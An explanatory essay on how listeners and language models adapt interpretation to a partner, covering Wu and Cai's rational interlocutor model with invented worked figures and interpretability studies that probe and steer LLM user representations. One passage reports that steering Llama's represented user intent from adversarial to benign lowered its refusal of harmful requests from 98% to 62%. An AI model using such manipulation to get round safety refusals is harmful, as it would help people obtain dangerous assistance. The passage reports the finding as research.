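The experiments on people measured how far interpretations and word choices shift with the partner. Wu and Cai's rational interlocutor model explains why they should shift. In the model, a listener works out what this particular partner most probably meant, and a speaker does the same calculation in reverse, from meaning to words. The model describes people and does not show that language models calculate this way.

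### Weighing the words against the speaker

The model builds on noisy-channel theories of comprehension, in which words are an imperfect guide to what someone meant. *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia* attributes this to speech errors, background conversation and lapses of attention. Suppose someone says "the mother gave the candle the daughter". They may have meant that the mother gave the daughter to the candle, or they may have left out "to" before "the daughter". The literal reading fits the words better, but people are much more likely to talk about giving a candle to a daughter. Since dropping a short word is a common mistake, people often choose the reading with "to".

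Wu and Cai make this calculation depend on the partner. If $u$ is the utterance and $m$ is a message the partner might have intended, then

$$P(m \mid u; \Pi, \Phi, \Lambda) \propto P(u \mid m; \Pi, \Phi) \times P(m; \Pi, \Lambda).$$

The channel, $P(u \mid m; \Pi, \Phi)$, is how likely this partner is to express the message $m$ as $u$. The message prior, $P(m; \Pi, \Lambda)$, is how likely this partner is to mean $m$ in the first place. The listener multiplies the two for each possible message, then divides each product by their sum so that the probabilities add up to 1.

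The Greek letters stand for the listener's beliefs about the partner:

- Identity ($\Pi$) covers attributes such as dialect, age and gender. It determines which word the partner normally uses for a message and which messages they normally have in mind.
- Fidelity ($\Phi$) is how reliably the partner keeps to those normal words. In Wu and Cai's simulations, a partner with a fidelity of 0.9 expresses a message in roughly the normal way nine times in ten, and otherwise produces a random form.
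- Knowledge ($\Lambda$) is how reliably the partner means the kind of thing that a knowledgeable person of that identity would mean. People expect medical topics from both an experienced physician and a first-year medical student, but a nonsensical remark about drugs is more surprising from the physician.

### "Bonnet" with invented numbers

Wu and Cai don't put numbers on "bonnet", so the ones here are invented. Suppose the listener initially considers an engine cover and a hat equally likely topics. In their review of speaker effects, Wu and Cai suggest that this is about right, because British and American people may be equally likely to talk about cars or hats. Suppose also that a British partner calls an engine cover a "bonnet" 90% of the time and an American only 5%, since Americans usually say "hood". Both use "bonnet" for the hat 30% of the time. The probability that "bonnet" means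 the engine cover is then

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 0.75$$

for the British partner and

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.05}{0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.3} \approx 0.14$$

for the American.

The two partners talk about hats equally often and use the same words for them. When the American says "bonnet", the hat is the more likely meaning only because an American who meant the engine cover would probably have said "hood". A listener therefore has to know which other word a partner could have used to adjust for that partner. A listener who doesn't know this would use 5% for both partners and get 0.14 each time. This fits the lack of a detectable accent effect in American listeners.

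Wu and Cai also write the rule in terms of surprisal. The listener adds the surprisal of the message to the surprisal of the word given that message, and chooses the message with the lowest total. The total for the hat is about 2.7 bits with either partner, while the total for the engine cover is about 1.2 bits with the British partner and 5.3 with the American. A listener who always chose the lowest total would answer "car" whenever the British partner said "bonnet" and "hat" whenever the American did. Real listeners are much less consistent, so the probabilities are more useful for predicting the results of experiments.

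### "Foundation" and what people talk about

"Foundation" can mean a cosmetic or the base of a building. Wu and Cai assume that all speakers use the word for both, so hearing it doesn't favour either meaning. The choice depends on which one the partner is likely to be talking about. In their example, a woman's voice makes the cosmetic more likely and a man's voice makes the building more likely. If, to use invented figures again, a listener gives the cosmetic a 70% chance with a woman and a 20% chance with a man before hearing the word, those chances stay the same after hearing it.

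The difference from "bonnet" is clearest when the rule compares two messages:

$$\log \frac{P(m_1 \mid u)}{P(m_2 \mid u)} = \log \frac{P(u \mid m_1)}{P(u \mid m_2)} + \log \frac{P(m_1)}{P(m_2)}.$$

With "bonnet", the speaker's identity changes the channel term, just after the equals sign. With "foundation", it changes the prior term, at the end. Fidelity affects only the channel term, and knowledge affects only the prior term.

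Wu and Cai cite no experiment on "foundation". The nearest evidence is the brain response they found when a man mentioned having a manicure, but that concerns expected topics, not word meanings. The assumption that everyone uses the same word may also be wrong. Someone who never wears foundation might call it "make-up", in which case the speaker's gender would also affect the channel term.

### When the partner's language is unreliable

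The two words lead to different predictions for a partner with low fidelity. Suppose that half of a partner's word choices are normal and the other half are random picks from ten words, one of which is "bonnet". The chance that the British partner says "bonnet" for an engine cover falls from 90% to

$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5.$$

It rises from 5% to 7.5% for the American partner, and for the hat it falls from 30% to 20% with either partner. The listener then draws these conclusions.

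| The partner's reliability | "Bonnet" is the engine cover: British / American partner | "Foundation" is the cosmetic: woman / man |
|---|---|---|
| Full fidelity and knowledge | 0.75 / 0.14 | 0.70 / 0.20 |
| Fidelity of 0.5 | 0.71 / 0.27 | 0.70 / 0.20 |
| Fidelity of 0 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.70 / 0.20 |
| Knowledge of 0 | 0.75 / 0.14 | 0.50 / 0.50 |

As fidelity falls, the effect of the speaker's identity should therefore weaken for "bonnet" and stay the same for "foundation". Listeners should also correct sentences like the one about the candle more often, because they trust the words less and rely more on what is plausible. Gibson and colleagues found this in 2017. Their listeners chose the reading with "to" more often if the speaker had a strong foreign accent. Wu and Cai list weaker dialect effects among the predictions that still need testing.

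How much the "bonnet" effect should weaken depends on what kind of mistakes the partner makes. If the random picks came from 10,000 words instead of ten, they would almost never produce "bonnet", so a listener who heard it could be nearly certain that it was not a random mistake. Even at a fidelity of 0.5, the probabilities would still be 0.75 and 0.14. An experiment with a speaker who makes all sorts of errors might therefore find no weakening even if the model is right. A speaker who often mixes up related words, such as "bonnet" and "hood", would be a better test.

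The prediction about knowledge is harder to believe. The less the speakers know, the smaller the difference between the woman and the man should be, until either meaning of "foundation" is equally likely from both. That makes sense for a specialised subject like medicine, but it's hard to see why knowing little about the world would make a woman more likely to mean a building.

Separating fidelity from knowledge in general has better support. In a 2025 experiment by Rao and colleagues, which Wu and Cai describe, people read sentences that supposedly came from either a language model or a human. When people thought a language model had written the sentences, implausible words produced a smaller brain response, while grammatical errors produced a larger late response. A single scale of competence would not predict these opposite changes. Wu and Cai suggest that people trust a language model's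 grammar but not its facts. However, they already knew these results when they published their model, so the results are not an independent test of it.

### Choosing a word for the partner

In production, the speaker knows the message and has to choose the utterance. Wu and Cai's rule is to choose the $u$ with the highest value of

$$\log P(m \mid u; \Pi, \Phi, \Lambda) + \log P(u; \Pi).$$

The speaker uses the comprehension rule to estimate $P(m \mid u; \Pi, \Phi, \Lambda)$, the chance that the partner recovers the intended message. The term $P(u; \Pi)$ reflects how readily the utterance comes to the speaker and how well it suits this kind of partner.

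The rule adapts the rational speech act model, in which a speaker weighs how informative an utterance is against how much effort it takes. *From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic version, in which the speaker imagines a listener who takes words literally and shares the speaker's vocabulary. Wu and Cai replace this listener with one who has a particular identity, fidelity and knowledge.

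Suppose a British speaker wants to mention an engine cover to an American. With the invented figures above, the American would understand "bonnet" correctly only 14% of the time. Suppose "hood" would work 90% of the time, but the speaker habitually favours "bonnet" by four to one. If we leave aside which word suits Americans, and multiply probabilities instead of adding logarithms, "bonnet" scores $0.14 \times 0.8 \approx 0.11$ and "hood" scores $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$, so the speaker says "hood". If the habit were nine to one, "bonnet" would score 0.13 and "hood" 0.09, so the speaker would say "bonnet" despite knowing that the listener is American.

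This calculation assumes that the American interprets "bonnet" as if another American had said it. But the American can hear the British accent and may adjust for it, in which case the speaker has less reason to switch. Wu and Cai's rule doesn't include this adjustment. The omission may matter little with American partners, because the accent had little effect on American listeners.

Speakers may also choose a partner's word for reasons other than being understood. An American would probably understand "flat" in a sentence about renting a home, and Wu and Cai explain the choice of "apartment" as suiting an American partner. The same speaker might therefore say "hood" to avoid a misunderstanding and "apartment" to follow convention. Researchers can't distinguish these motives if they only count American words.

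The production rule also explains why people choose their words more carefully when speaking to partners with limited language skills, even though they give less weight to those partners' exact words when listening. In the model, both behaviors follow from low fidelity. The partner's words are weak evidence of what the partner means, and the speaker's words may be misunderstood unless the speaker adds detail, such as "the red cup on the table" instead of "the cup". The model predicts that speakers will go back to saying less when a partner is likely to misunderstand almost anything, because more detail then hardly helps.

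This explanation assumes that a partner is equally reliable as a speaker and as a listener. Wu and Cai propose testing this by checking whether people who have learned to distrust someone's words also explain things more fully when they talk to that person. They expect the assumption to be weakest for artificial partners, because a voice assistant can speak fluently and still mishear.

### When the listener is unsure who is speaking

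Wu and Cai fix the partner's identity at one value, so the listener has no doubt about whether the partner is British or American. A real accent or spelling often leaves some doubt. The model needs an addition to deal with this, which is to sum over the partner's possible backgrounds $b$:

$$P(m \mid u) \propto \sum_b P(b)\, P(u \mid m, b)\, P(m \mid b).$$

If the listener is 80% sure that the partner is British, the chance of hearing "bonnet" for an engine cover is

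$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.73.$$

For the hat it is still 0.3, and the two messages are still equally likely beforehand. The engine cover therefore has a probability of $0.73 / 1.03 \approx 0.71$.

The word is also evidence about who is speaking. In this example, a British partner says "bonnet" for one message or the other 60% of the time and an American 17.5% of the time, so hearing it should raise the listener's belief that the partner is British from 80% to 93%. Averaging the earlier answers, 0.75 and 0.14, with these updated weights gives 0.71 again. Averaging them in proportions of 80 to 20 gives 0.63, which is too low because it ignores this evidence. The review by Wu and Cai includes a similar rule for updating beliefs about a speaker from what they say. The earlier sum gives the right answer without the listener deciding who is speaking, which makes it harder to tell from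 a text predictor's answers whether it has a partner model.

Wilbanks, in *Modeling the Influence of Confidence in Social Cues During Speech Perception*, also used such a weighted sum, to model how listeners classify sounds between "s" and "sh". Men's "s" tends to be lower in frequency than women's, so a listener should more readily accept a low sound as "s" from a man. Johnson and Strand found in 1996 that listeners did this, but that the effect was weaker for voices less typical of their gender. Wilbanks reproduced the pattern by assuming that listeners assigned a probability of 0%, 30%, 60% or 100% to the speaker being a woman, depending on the voice. Wilbanks chose these percentages to fit the pattern, so the result shows only that a weighted sum could explain it.

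Hawkins and colleagues treat the partner's whole vocabulary as uncertain, not just their nationality. In their theory, people start from what words usually mean in their community and revise this for each partner as they talk. This explains conceptual pacts, such as when two partners shorten "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" to "martini" over a few rounds. A listener could also learn that a particular American says "bonnet" for an engine cover.

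A correct calculation can still lead to a misunderstanding if the listener's beliefs are wrong. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) points out that a listener can be very confident of the wrong meaning. Someone who hears an American accent would be 86% sure that "bonnet" means a hat, even if the speaker is a mechanic who has worked in Leeds for 20 years.

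The same paper separates the probability of a meaning from the loss caused by acting on it wrongly. Suppose someone has to buy a bonnet for a partner who is 80% likely to be British, and a useless car part would waste £200 and a useless hat £20. The hat is probably the wrong item, but buying it has the lower expected loss, at about $0.71 \times 20 \approx £14$ compared with $0.29 \times 200 = £58$ for the car part.

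The invented figures also make identity matter far more than it did in the accent experiments. The odds of the engine-cover meaning are 18 times higher for a British partner than for an American one, whereas the accent changed people's odds by a factor of about 1.6. Uncertainty about the speaker could explain a smaller effect, but Wu and Cai offer another explanation. They add a partner weight, $\omega$, for how much a listener takes the partner into account. It ranges from 0, where the listener interprets everyone in the same way, to 1, where they rely fully on the partner model.

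If a British listener's general expectation is British usage, then for an American partner the chance of hearing "bonnet" for an engine cover becomes

$$\omega \times 0.05 + (1-\omega) \times 0.9.$$

A weight of 0.4 reduces the difference in odds from 18 to about 1.6. But the same formula describes a listener who gives full weight to the partner and thinks there is a 60% chance that they are British. Both listeners would respond to "bonnet" in the same way, so their replies can't show whether a listener doubts that the speaker is American or knows it and pays little attention to it. Asking listeners where they think the speaker comes from would help distinguish these two explanations.

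## What language models represent internally about their users

Two listeners, or two language models, can give the same reply to "bonnet" for different reasons. With a language model, however, researchers can inspect the numbers it computes between receiving a message and answering it. If a chatbot has a partner model, some of those numbers should represent the user, and changing them should change how the chatbot interprets the user's words.

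### Reading and changing a representation

A linear probe works on the vector $h$ that a model has computed at one layer, often at the last token of a conversation. To read dialect, a researcher would collect such vectors from many conversations, label each with the user's dialect, and find weights $w$ and a constant $b$ for which

$$P(\text{American} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

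is close to 1 for American users and close to 0 for British ones. The term $w \cdot h$ multiplies each number in the vector by its weight and adds up the results. For a trait with several values, such as age group, the probe has a set of weights for each value and chooses the one with the highest score.

If the probe is accurate on new conversations, the vectors contain information about dialect, but the model may not use it. When a user mentions London, later vectors contain some trace of that word, and a probe with thousands of weights can find it even if the model's later layers don't use it. The probe may also have learned to detect something that often accompanies the dialect, such as a topic.

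Steering tests whether a representation affects the output. The researcher keeps the text the same and adds a direction $v$ to the model's activations,

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The direction can come from a probe's weights or from the difference between the average vectors for two groups of users. A large enough push in any direction will disturb a model, so a good experiment also tries random directions of the same size.

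### The dashboard study

Much of the later research builds on *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, which Yida Chen, Fernanda Viégas, Martin Wattenberg and colleagues published in 2024. In their 2024 public lecture *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*, Viégas and Wattenberg describe an observation that raised the question of what models represent about their users. ChatGPT was using masculine forms for a user who wrote in Portuguese, then switched to feminine ones after the user mentioned wearing a dress.

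In one study, researchers generated conversations in which language models played users of different ages, genders, education levels and economic status. They then trained probes to predict these traits from a chatbot's activations during the conversations. A probe on the middle layers distinguished upper from lower economic status with 97% accuracy.

The researchers then changed the representation. When a user asked how to travel from Boston to Hawaii, the chatbot mentioned airlines with direct or connecting flights. After the researchers shifted the activations towards low economic status, it answered the same question by saying there were no direct flights. The dashboard showed people the probes' estimates about them and let them adjust those estimates. Participants were very interested, but some felt uncomfortable, and many became more distrustful of the chatbot.

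In a follow-up, *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) repeated the steering on 120 requests with several open models. Changing the user representation had the same effects on the answers as stating the trait in the conversation. As they gradually raised the represented economic status, the models suggested increasingly expensive items. Their probes, trained only on synthetic conversations, identified the gender of real Reddit users from their comments with 89.5% accuracy. Chen and colleagues conclude that this "User Model" is a basic mechanism behind chatbot behaviour.

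This is good evidence that the directions affect answers, but what they represent is less clear. The simulated users mostly revealed their traits through stereotypes, so a direction for "wealthy user" could partly be a direction for expensive things. If so, adding it would raise the suggested prices even if the model didn't represent anyone as wealthy.

### When a stated identity conflicts with the cues

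*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) separated what users say about themselves from what they talk about. The user's side of each conversation came from templates, and three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2) supplied the replies. After an introduction, the user asked for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits over six rounds.

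The introduction either stated a trait, as in "Hello, I am a 16-year-old", or gave no information. The traits were age (four groups), gender (three), race (four) and socio-economic status (two). The topics were neutral, such as bread, or among 404 items that the researchers had linked to particular groups, such as miso soup for Asian users and beer for men. They took most of these items from social science articles.

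| Introduction | Topics | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No trait stated | Neutral | 250 |
| No trait stated | Stereotyped | 3,000 |
| Trait stated | Neutral | 3,250 |
| Trait stated | Stereotyped for a different group | 7,500 |

The researchers trained the probes only on introductions, each followed by a sentence such as "I think the race of this user is". The probes' possible outputs included one for no information. In all three models, the probes reached 100% accuracy before the second half of the layers. The researchers took readings during a conversation by temporarily inserting the same sentence. They also measured which group's name had the lowest surprisal as the next word, and asked the model questions such as "What is my race?"

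With neutral topics, the models mostly retained what the user had stated. Probes of Llama stayed above 90% accuracy for every trait through all six rounds, while accuracy for age fell to 67% in OLMo. Surprisal measurements showed that the user's economic status was still the most probable answer at least 99% of the time in every model, but the figure for gender fell to 69% in Gemma. These conversations were short compared with ChatGPT's word association sessions, which had 56 words and in which the introduction gradually lost influence.

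When users did not state their identity, stereotyped topics strongly affected how the probes classified them. Gemma's probe classified the user as Asian after 98.8% of conversations with stereotypically Asian content, compared with 7.4% of neutral ones. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero. The models almost never named the stereotyped group when the user asked directly. But when one such user asked Llama for a story about a festival from "my culture", it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

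The conversations in which users' interests conflicted with their stated identity are the most relevant to partner models. Gemma's probe chose the stereotyped group more often than the stated one when users said they were white but had interests associated with another race, when they said they were non-binary but had stereotypically male or female interests, and whenever the interests were stereotypically Asian or Hispanic. In these cases, it chose the stereotyped group 56% to 74% of the time and the stated one 24% to 39%. Llama was less affected, though its probe still gave the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations. Gemma's answers changed as well. When the user asked for something that depended on gender, such as a short biography with pronouns, Gemma referred to the stereotyped gender in 8% to 26% more of its answers.

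If someone says "I'm a man," learning that he enjoys designing clothes gives the listener little reason to doubt it. A representation that changes in response to such a detail looks more like a running total of associations than a model of a particular person. But people also revise their impressions of a partner, so it could be a partner model that gives stereotypes too much weight.

The inserted sentence makes the results harder to interpret. It ends where the next word would name a race or gender, so the probe may be detecting the word the model is about to produce. "Miso soup" could make "Asian" a likely completion by association, and the model might have inferred nothing about the user before the inserted sentence prompted it to.

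The steering results raise the same doubt. Neplenbroek and colleagues added the probe's weights for the stated group to ten of the later layers. That group then had the lowest surprisal in more than 77% of the conflicting conversations, and the models named it more often in their answers. With strong enough steering, Gemma answered with only the group's name. The direction therefore seems to at least partly represent the word "Asian", not just a user who is Asian. Steering towards "no information" worked less well, because it generally made the models name the stereotyped group more often when answering indirect questions.

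### From scripted cues to real conversations

A probe that works on scripted introductions may not work on ordinary conversations. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* with Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and OLMo 3, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. After each conversation, they asked the model multiple-choice questions about 13 traits of its user, such as continent, education and intent, and used its answers as labels. They then tested whether a probe could predict those answers from the model's activations.

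The table gives the probes' F1 scores, which combine how often a probe's classifications are right with how many of the true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Training data | Tested on scripted cues | Tested on natural conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted cues | 0.98–0.99 | 0.39–0.43 |
| Natural conversations | 0.58–0.72 | 0.70–0.72 |

The near-perfect accuracy of earlier probes is therefore a poor guide to what models represent in normal use. A dialect probe trained on "I am a British English speaker" might likewise miss any representation the model forms when a user just writes "colour" and "flat".

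Even a probe that predicts a model's answers about its user can be wrong about the user. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) tested probes on Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 using conversations with real people who had reported their own traits. The probes usually did slightly better than guessing in some of the later layers. The best F1 scores were about 0.4 when the probe chose among all the groups and about 0.7 when it chose between two equally common ones. The researchers also asked Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, about the users directly instead of probing it. It did better than always guessing the most common group for only two of seven traits, gender and English proficiency.

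English proficiency was also the trait that the probes predicted most accurately. Like dialect, it shows in how people write, whatever the topic. A model may therefore infer a user's dialect more easily than their religion or marital status, though the study didn't test dialect.

The same study examined what did influence the models' advice by adding questions about salaries, benefits and medical care to the end of the real conversations. The topic of the conversation predicted the answers better than the user's traits did. For example, users who had discussed luxury travel got higher salary recommendations, and those who had discussed looking for a job got lower ones. Gemma's salary recommendations differed by about $1,680 on average between users who had discussed different topics and by about $1,500 between users who had discussed the same topic, whether or not the users belonged to the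 same demographic group. The association account would predict this result. However, the result concerns advice and not word meaning, and a conversation about luxury travel is also some evidence about the person having it.

A single word can change a probe's reading. In *What gives you away*, adding luxury wording such as "five-star" to a request changed the inferred economic status in 6 of 10 cases, while budget wording such as "cheapest" did so in only 1 of 16. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* examined how quickly such readings change in Llama 3.2, a small model with 3 billion parameters. When the text included an announcement that a new user had taken over, the probe's reading of age switched to the correct group immediately. Without an announcement, the switch usually took about one turn. The immediate switch is some evidence that the representation concerns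 a person, because the announcement means that the earlier text no longer applies to the current user.

### Changing the representation while the text stays the same

Holmov and colleagues designed their method to both read and change representations. They compress the vector $h$ at the end of a conversation into 128 numbers, $v = Ah$. They then give a question about the user to a second copy of the model, which never sees the conversation, and add $Bv$ to its activations. They train $A$ and $B$ until the second copy gives nearly the same answers as the first. Any information the second copy has about the user must have come through those 128 numbers.

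The researchers then shifted the 128 numbers from one value of a trait to another, such as from male to female. In Llama, this changed 78% of the answers about that trait, while steering with the uncompressed vectors changed 21% and random directions changed 13%. Shifting the 128 numbers also changed 37% of the answers about other traits, so the method did not precisely target one trait.

Their clearest result concerns how often a model refuses harmful requests. Llama refused 98% of the requests in a standard test, but only 62% of the same requests after the researchers shifted its representation of the user's intent from adversarial to benign. The effect was specific to intent, since shifting the user's represented gender changed refusals no more than a shift in a random direction did. A model's representation of the user's intent can therefore influence how it responds to the same text.

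In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained decoders to extract a model's assumptions about its user from its activations. This worked better than asking the model directly, and the decoders also predicted how the model's behaviour would change after targeted edits.

Yan, Wu and Le (2026) acknowledge in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* that steering alone does not rule out association. They compared pairs of conversations on the same topics, only one of which contained cues to race, gender or age, such as cultural references or slang. Both conversations ended with the same request for five film recommendations. The more the cues changed the activations at certain layers, the more they tended to change the recommendations, with correlations of up to 0.87.

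To reduce the influence of a cue, they subtracted its direction:

$$h' = h - \alpha (v \cdot h) v,$$

where $v$ has length 1. In Qwen3-8B, the share of recommended films associated with the cued race fell by 13 percentage points in conversations that also had age cues, and by 9 points in those with gender cues. A random direction made almost no difference. These results are for $\alpha = 5$, however. A value of 1 removes the direction exactly, while a value of 5 reverses it and makes it four times as strong. The effect grew with $\alpha$, so simply removing the direction did less.

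Yan and colleagues point out that their experiment can't show whether a model is representing the user's demographic group or continuing the topic. If a user mentions a holiday that mainly Black Americans celebrate, a model might recommend films by Black directors because it represents the user as Black or because the films are related to the holiday. Removing the direction would reduce both effects.

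### The user, the assistant and other people

A partner model also has to attach each trait to the right person. In their lecture, Viégas and Wattenberg ask whether a probe picks up attributes of the user or only of the user's words. They compared messages such as "I have a Rolls-Royce car" and "George told me his friend has a Rolls-Royce car", varying the brand from Kia to Rolls-Royce. If the probe responded only to words associated with wealth, changing the brand should affect its output equally in both. They interpret the results as evidence that the language model represents the user in a way that goes beyond simple word associations.

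The two messages also differ in length and grammar, and the probe could have learned to detect "I have" followed by an expensive brand. But that pattern already links the car to the writer, which is much of what a partner model has to do. Another test message, "My dad has a Rolls-Royce car", is a harder case because a father's wealth is real evidence about his child. The templates in *Reading Between the Prompts* included no comparison with another person, since the miso soup was always the user's own.

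Other studies examine how models represent the assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links a chatbot's default character to a single direction in its activations. The model's position along this direction can drift during some kinds of conversation. *Many Are My Names* (2026) compared Gemma 3 acting as the default assistant, playing an assigned persona, and writing a character in a story. The personas became more distinct from the default assistant over successive layers, as the model added an "immersive state" and content specific to the persona. The immersive state also sometimes appeared when a user expressed strong emotions to the default assistant, which then became oddly theatrical.

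The way a user writes can therefore affect how the model represents its own character. Dialect could have a similar effect. A British user might lead a chatbot to play a British character, which would then answer "bonnet" with "car" without the model having represented the user as British.

Research on emotions gives more direct evidence that models represent the two speakers in a conversation separately. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, has distinct representations for the emotion in the present speaker's turn and in the other speaker's. A model could likewise represent the dialect of the person writing separately from that of the person who will reply. But emotions change from one message to the next, while a partner model of dialect has to last for the whole conversation.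 None of these studies looked for separate representations of the user's dialect and the assistant's.

### The missing test of "bonnet"

To connect this research to word meaning, someone would have to find a representation of the user's dialect, change it while keeping the text the same, and see whether the interpretation of "bonnet" changes. If $v$ points from British towards American users, the prediction is

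$$P(\text{hat} \mid \text{text},\, h + \alpha v) > P(\text{hat} \mid \text{text},\, h - \alpha v).$$

No published study seems to have tested whether a language model's internal representation of its user affects how it interprets words. Scott and colleagues established part of this link by swapping the vectors for words like "mouse" between sentences, which changed the model's predictions. But those vectors came from sentences about animals and computers, not from different speakers.

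The trait closest to dialect in the steering studies is the user's continent, one of the 13 traits Holmov and colleagues included. Continent is only a rough substitute for dialect, because many Europeans don't speak British English. It also may not guide the models' word choice. The average user representation in all three models corresponded to a European, though with low confidence, but language models generally write American English by default.

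Even if the prediction held, the direction might represent America in general and make the hat meaning of "bonnet" more likely no matter who used the word. The experiment would therefore need a second condition in which the user quotes the word from someone else, such as a British aunt. If the direction represents the user's dialect, steering it should affect how the model interprets the user's own "bonnet" much more than the aunt's. It should also have little effect on words such as "post", whose two meanings are common in both countries. Steering another trait, such as gender, should not produce the same shift.

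A failure to find an effect would be harder to interpret. *User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models* reports that models encode user personas in several dimensions together, so a single direction might capture only part of a user's dialect. Holmov and colleagues' method allows for this by using 128 numbers. They have released their code, data and trained maps, so another group could replace continent with dialect and test the method on the words from the accent experiments.

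## Telling a model of the speaker from association between words

Steering a representation requires access to a model's activations, which outside researchers don't have for most commercial chatbots. But prompts alone can help show whether a chatbot is using a model of the speaker or associations between words, if they do more than introduce the user as British or American. Both explanations have serious defenders, and one paper gives arguments for both.

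### The case for a partner model

Cai and colleagues describe ChatGPT and Vicuna as "sensitive to the user's dialectal background", both when interpreting words and when choosing them. They suggest that psychologists could use such chatbots as models of language users, for example to generate hypotheses or estimate effect sizes. On this reading, the chatbot infers something about a person from the introduction, as a human listener does from an accent.

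Cai and colleagues claim that chatbots are sensitive to someone's background, but don't make the stronger claim that chatbots have a representation of it. Andreas makes the stronger claim about language models in general. In his view, they sometimes infer partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of a text's author, and of other people mentioned in it.

He reasons from the training data. The internet is full of contradictions, but most documents on it have one author with fairly consistent views. Suppose a text begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". To continue it well, a model has to predict what else a person with this belief would say. Similarly, someone who writes "colour" and "lorry" will probably call a car's hood a "bonnet", so a model that infers a British author will predict the rest of the text better.

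Andreas supports this with an experiment by Radford and colleagues from 2017. They trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. One of its 4,096 units indicated whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy. When the researchers held this unit at a high or low value, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews. Predicting text was enough for the network to develop a variable for what the reviewer wanted to convey.

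The network had only an author to represent, and no separate user, as in Andreas's artificial encyclopedia. Andreas also gives an example with two people, a story in which Syd has eaten Lou's lunch and wants to hide it. GPT-3 completed the story by having Syd refill the lunchbox from a vending machine, which makes sense only if Lou doesn't know what Syd knows. But this is a single example, and Andreas describes the evidence as covering narrow slices of belief and intention. He also cites work in which models lost track of who or what a text referred to when it contained distracting material.

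### The case for association

The best-known statement of the opposing view is *The False Promise of ChatGPT* by Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023). They call ChatGPT "a lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching" and argue that it extrapolates from correlations, while people look for explanations. For example, they suggest that such a program might misinterpret "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John refuses to talk to people, by analogy with "John ate", which means that John ate something. The correct meaning is that John is so stubborn that nobody can talk to him.

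Chomsky and colleagues don't discuss dialect, but their view implies that ChatGPT would connect "bonnet" with hats after a speaker was introduced as American because the words have occurred together, without representing what "bonnet" would have meant from someone else. They regard the ability to say what would have happened in other circumstances as essential to explanation, and a partner model should provide that ability for a change of speaker.

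However, the essay is an incomplete argument against partner models. It reports no test of the sentence about John. It also infers limits on what a system can represent from the fact that training rewards prediction, but the review network is a counterexample, at least for something as simple as a reviewer's attitude.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that people who communicate model each other's mental states. They say readers do this even with a writer they have never met, by forming a partial idea of who the writer is and what they have in common. By contrast, they argue, text from a language model does not rest on "any model of the reader's state of mind", because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. They add that readers are so used to finding intentions behind words that they find them in a model's output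 too. A researcher who sees the reply "hat" could also mistakenly find an intention behind it.

This warning still applies, but the argument from training data is weaker than it looks. People wrote most of the text for readers, and their adaptations to those readers left traces that a model could learn. Chatbots such as Vicuna are also trained further on conversations. And a representation of the user's dialect is much simpler than a model of their state of mind. A chatbot could have the kind of partner model relevant to "bonnet" without any grasp of what its user is thinking.

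Cai and colleagues attribute the dialect effect to attention to earlier words, which can also support the association account. They give the same explanation for an experiment in which a sentence about a post in an accountancy firm changed the later interpretation of "post". That experiment didn't involve a speaker's identity, so perhaps the dialect effect doesn't depend on one either.

But attention only makes earlier text available, and another of their experiments shows that chatbots don't always use it. In "The hunter killed the dangerous poacher with a rifle", either man could have the rifle. People are more likely to think the poacher had it if an earlier sentence mentioned two poachers, because "with a rifle" would then identify which one was killed. ChatGPT chose the poacher 6% of the time whether there had been one poacher or two, and Vicuna's answers hardly changed either. Attention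 therefore can't fully explain the dialect effect, and the chatbots must also have learned something that made the introduction relevant to "bonnet".

### A model that plays a part

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, suggest a description that doesn't depend on either explanation: a chatbot plays a character. Hidden text at the start of the conversation sketches the character, and everything that follows can extend or change it. Unlike an actor with a script, the model keeps open a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, and the range narrows as the conversation goes on.

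They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays it thinks of an object and sticks to it. If the user has a chatbot regenerate the final answer, where it reveals its object, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers, because it had never chosen one.

The same method could test whether a chatbot has settled on a single guess about its user. Suppose a user writes "colour" but nothing else that suggests a country, and then asks the chatbot to guess where they are from. If it answers Britain on one attempt and Australia on another, it has not settled on either. It could still have a partner model, but one that holds a spread of possibilities, since a sensible listener would be unsure too.

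Shanahan and colleagues say they take no position on whether a model contains representations of these characters. Role-play is therefore compatible with both explanations, and with the possibility that a British introduction mainly changes the chatbot's own character.

### Why a good predictor looks as if it models speakers

Both explanations fit every result so far because a good predictor of text will behave as if it considered who might be speaking, even if nothing inside it represents a speaker. This is easy to check in Andreas's artificial encyclopedia, where type A authors choose statements only from one set, type B authors only from another, and type O authors from both. Each type writes a third of the articles.

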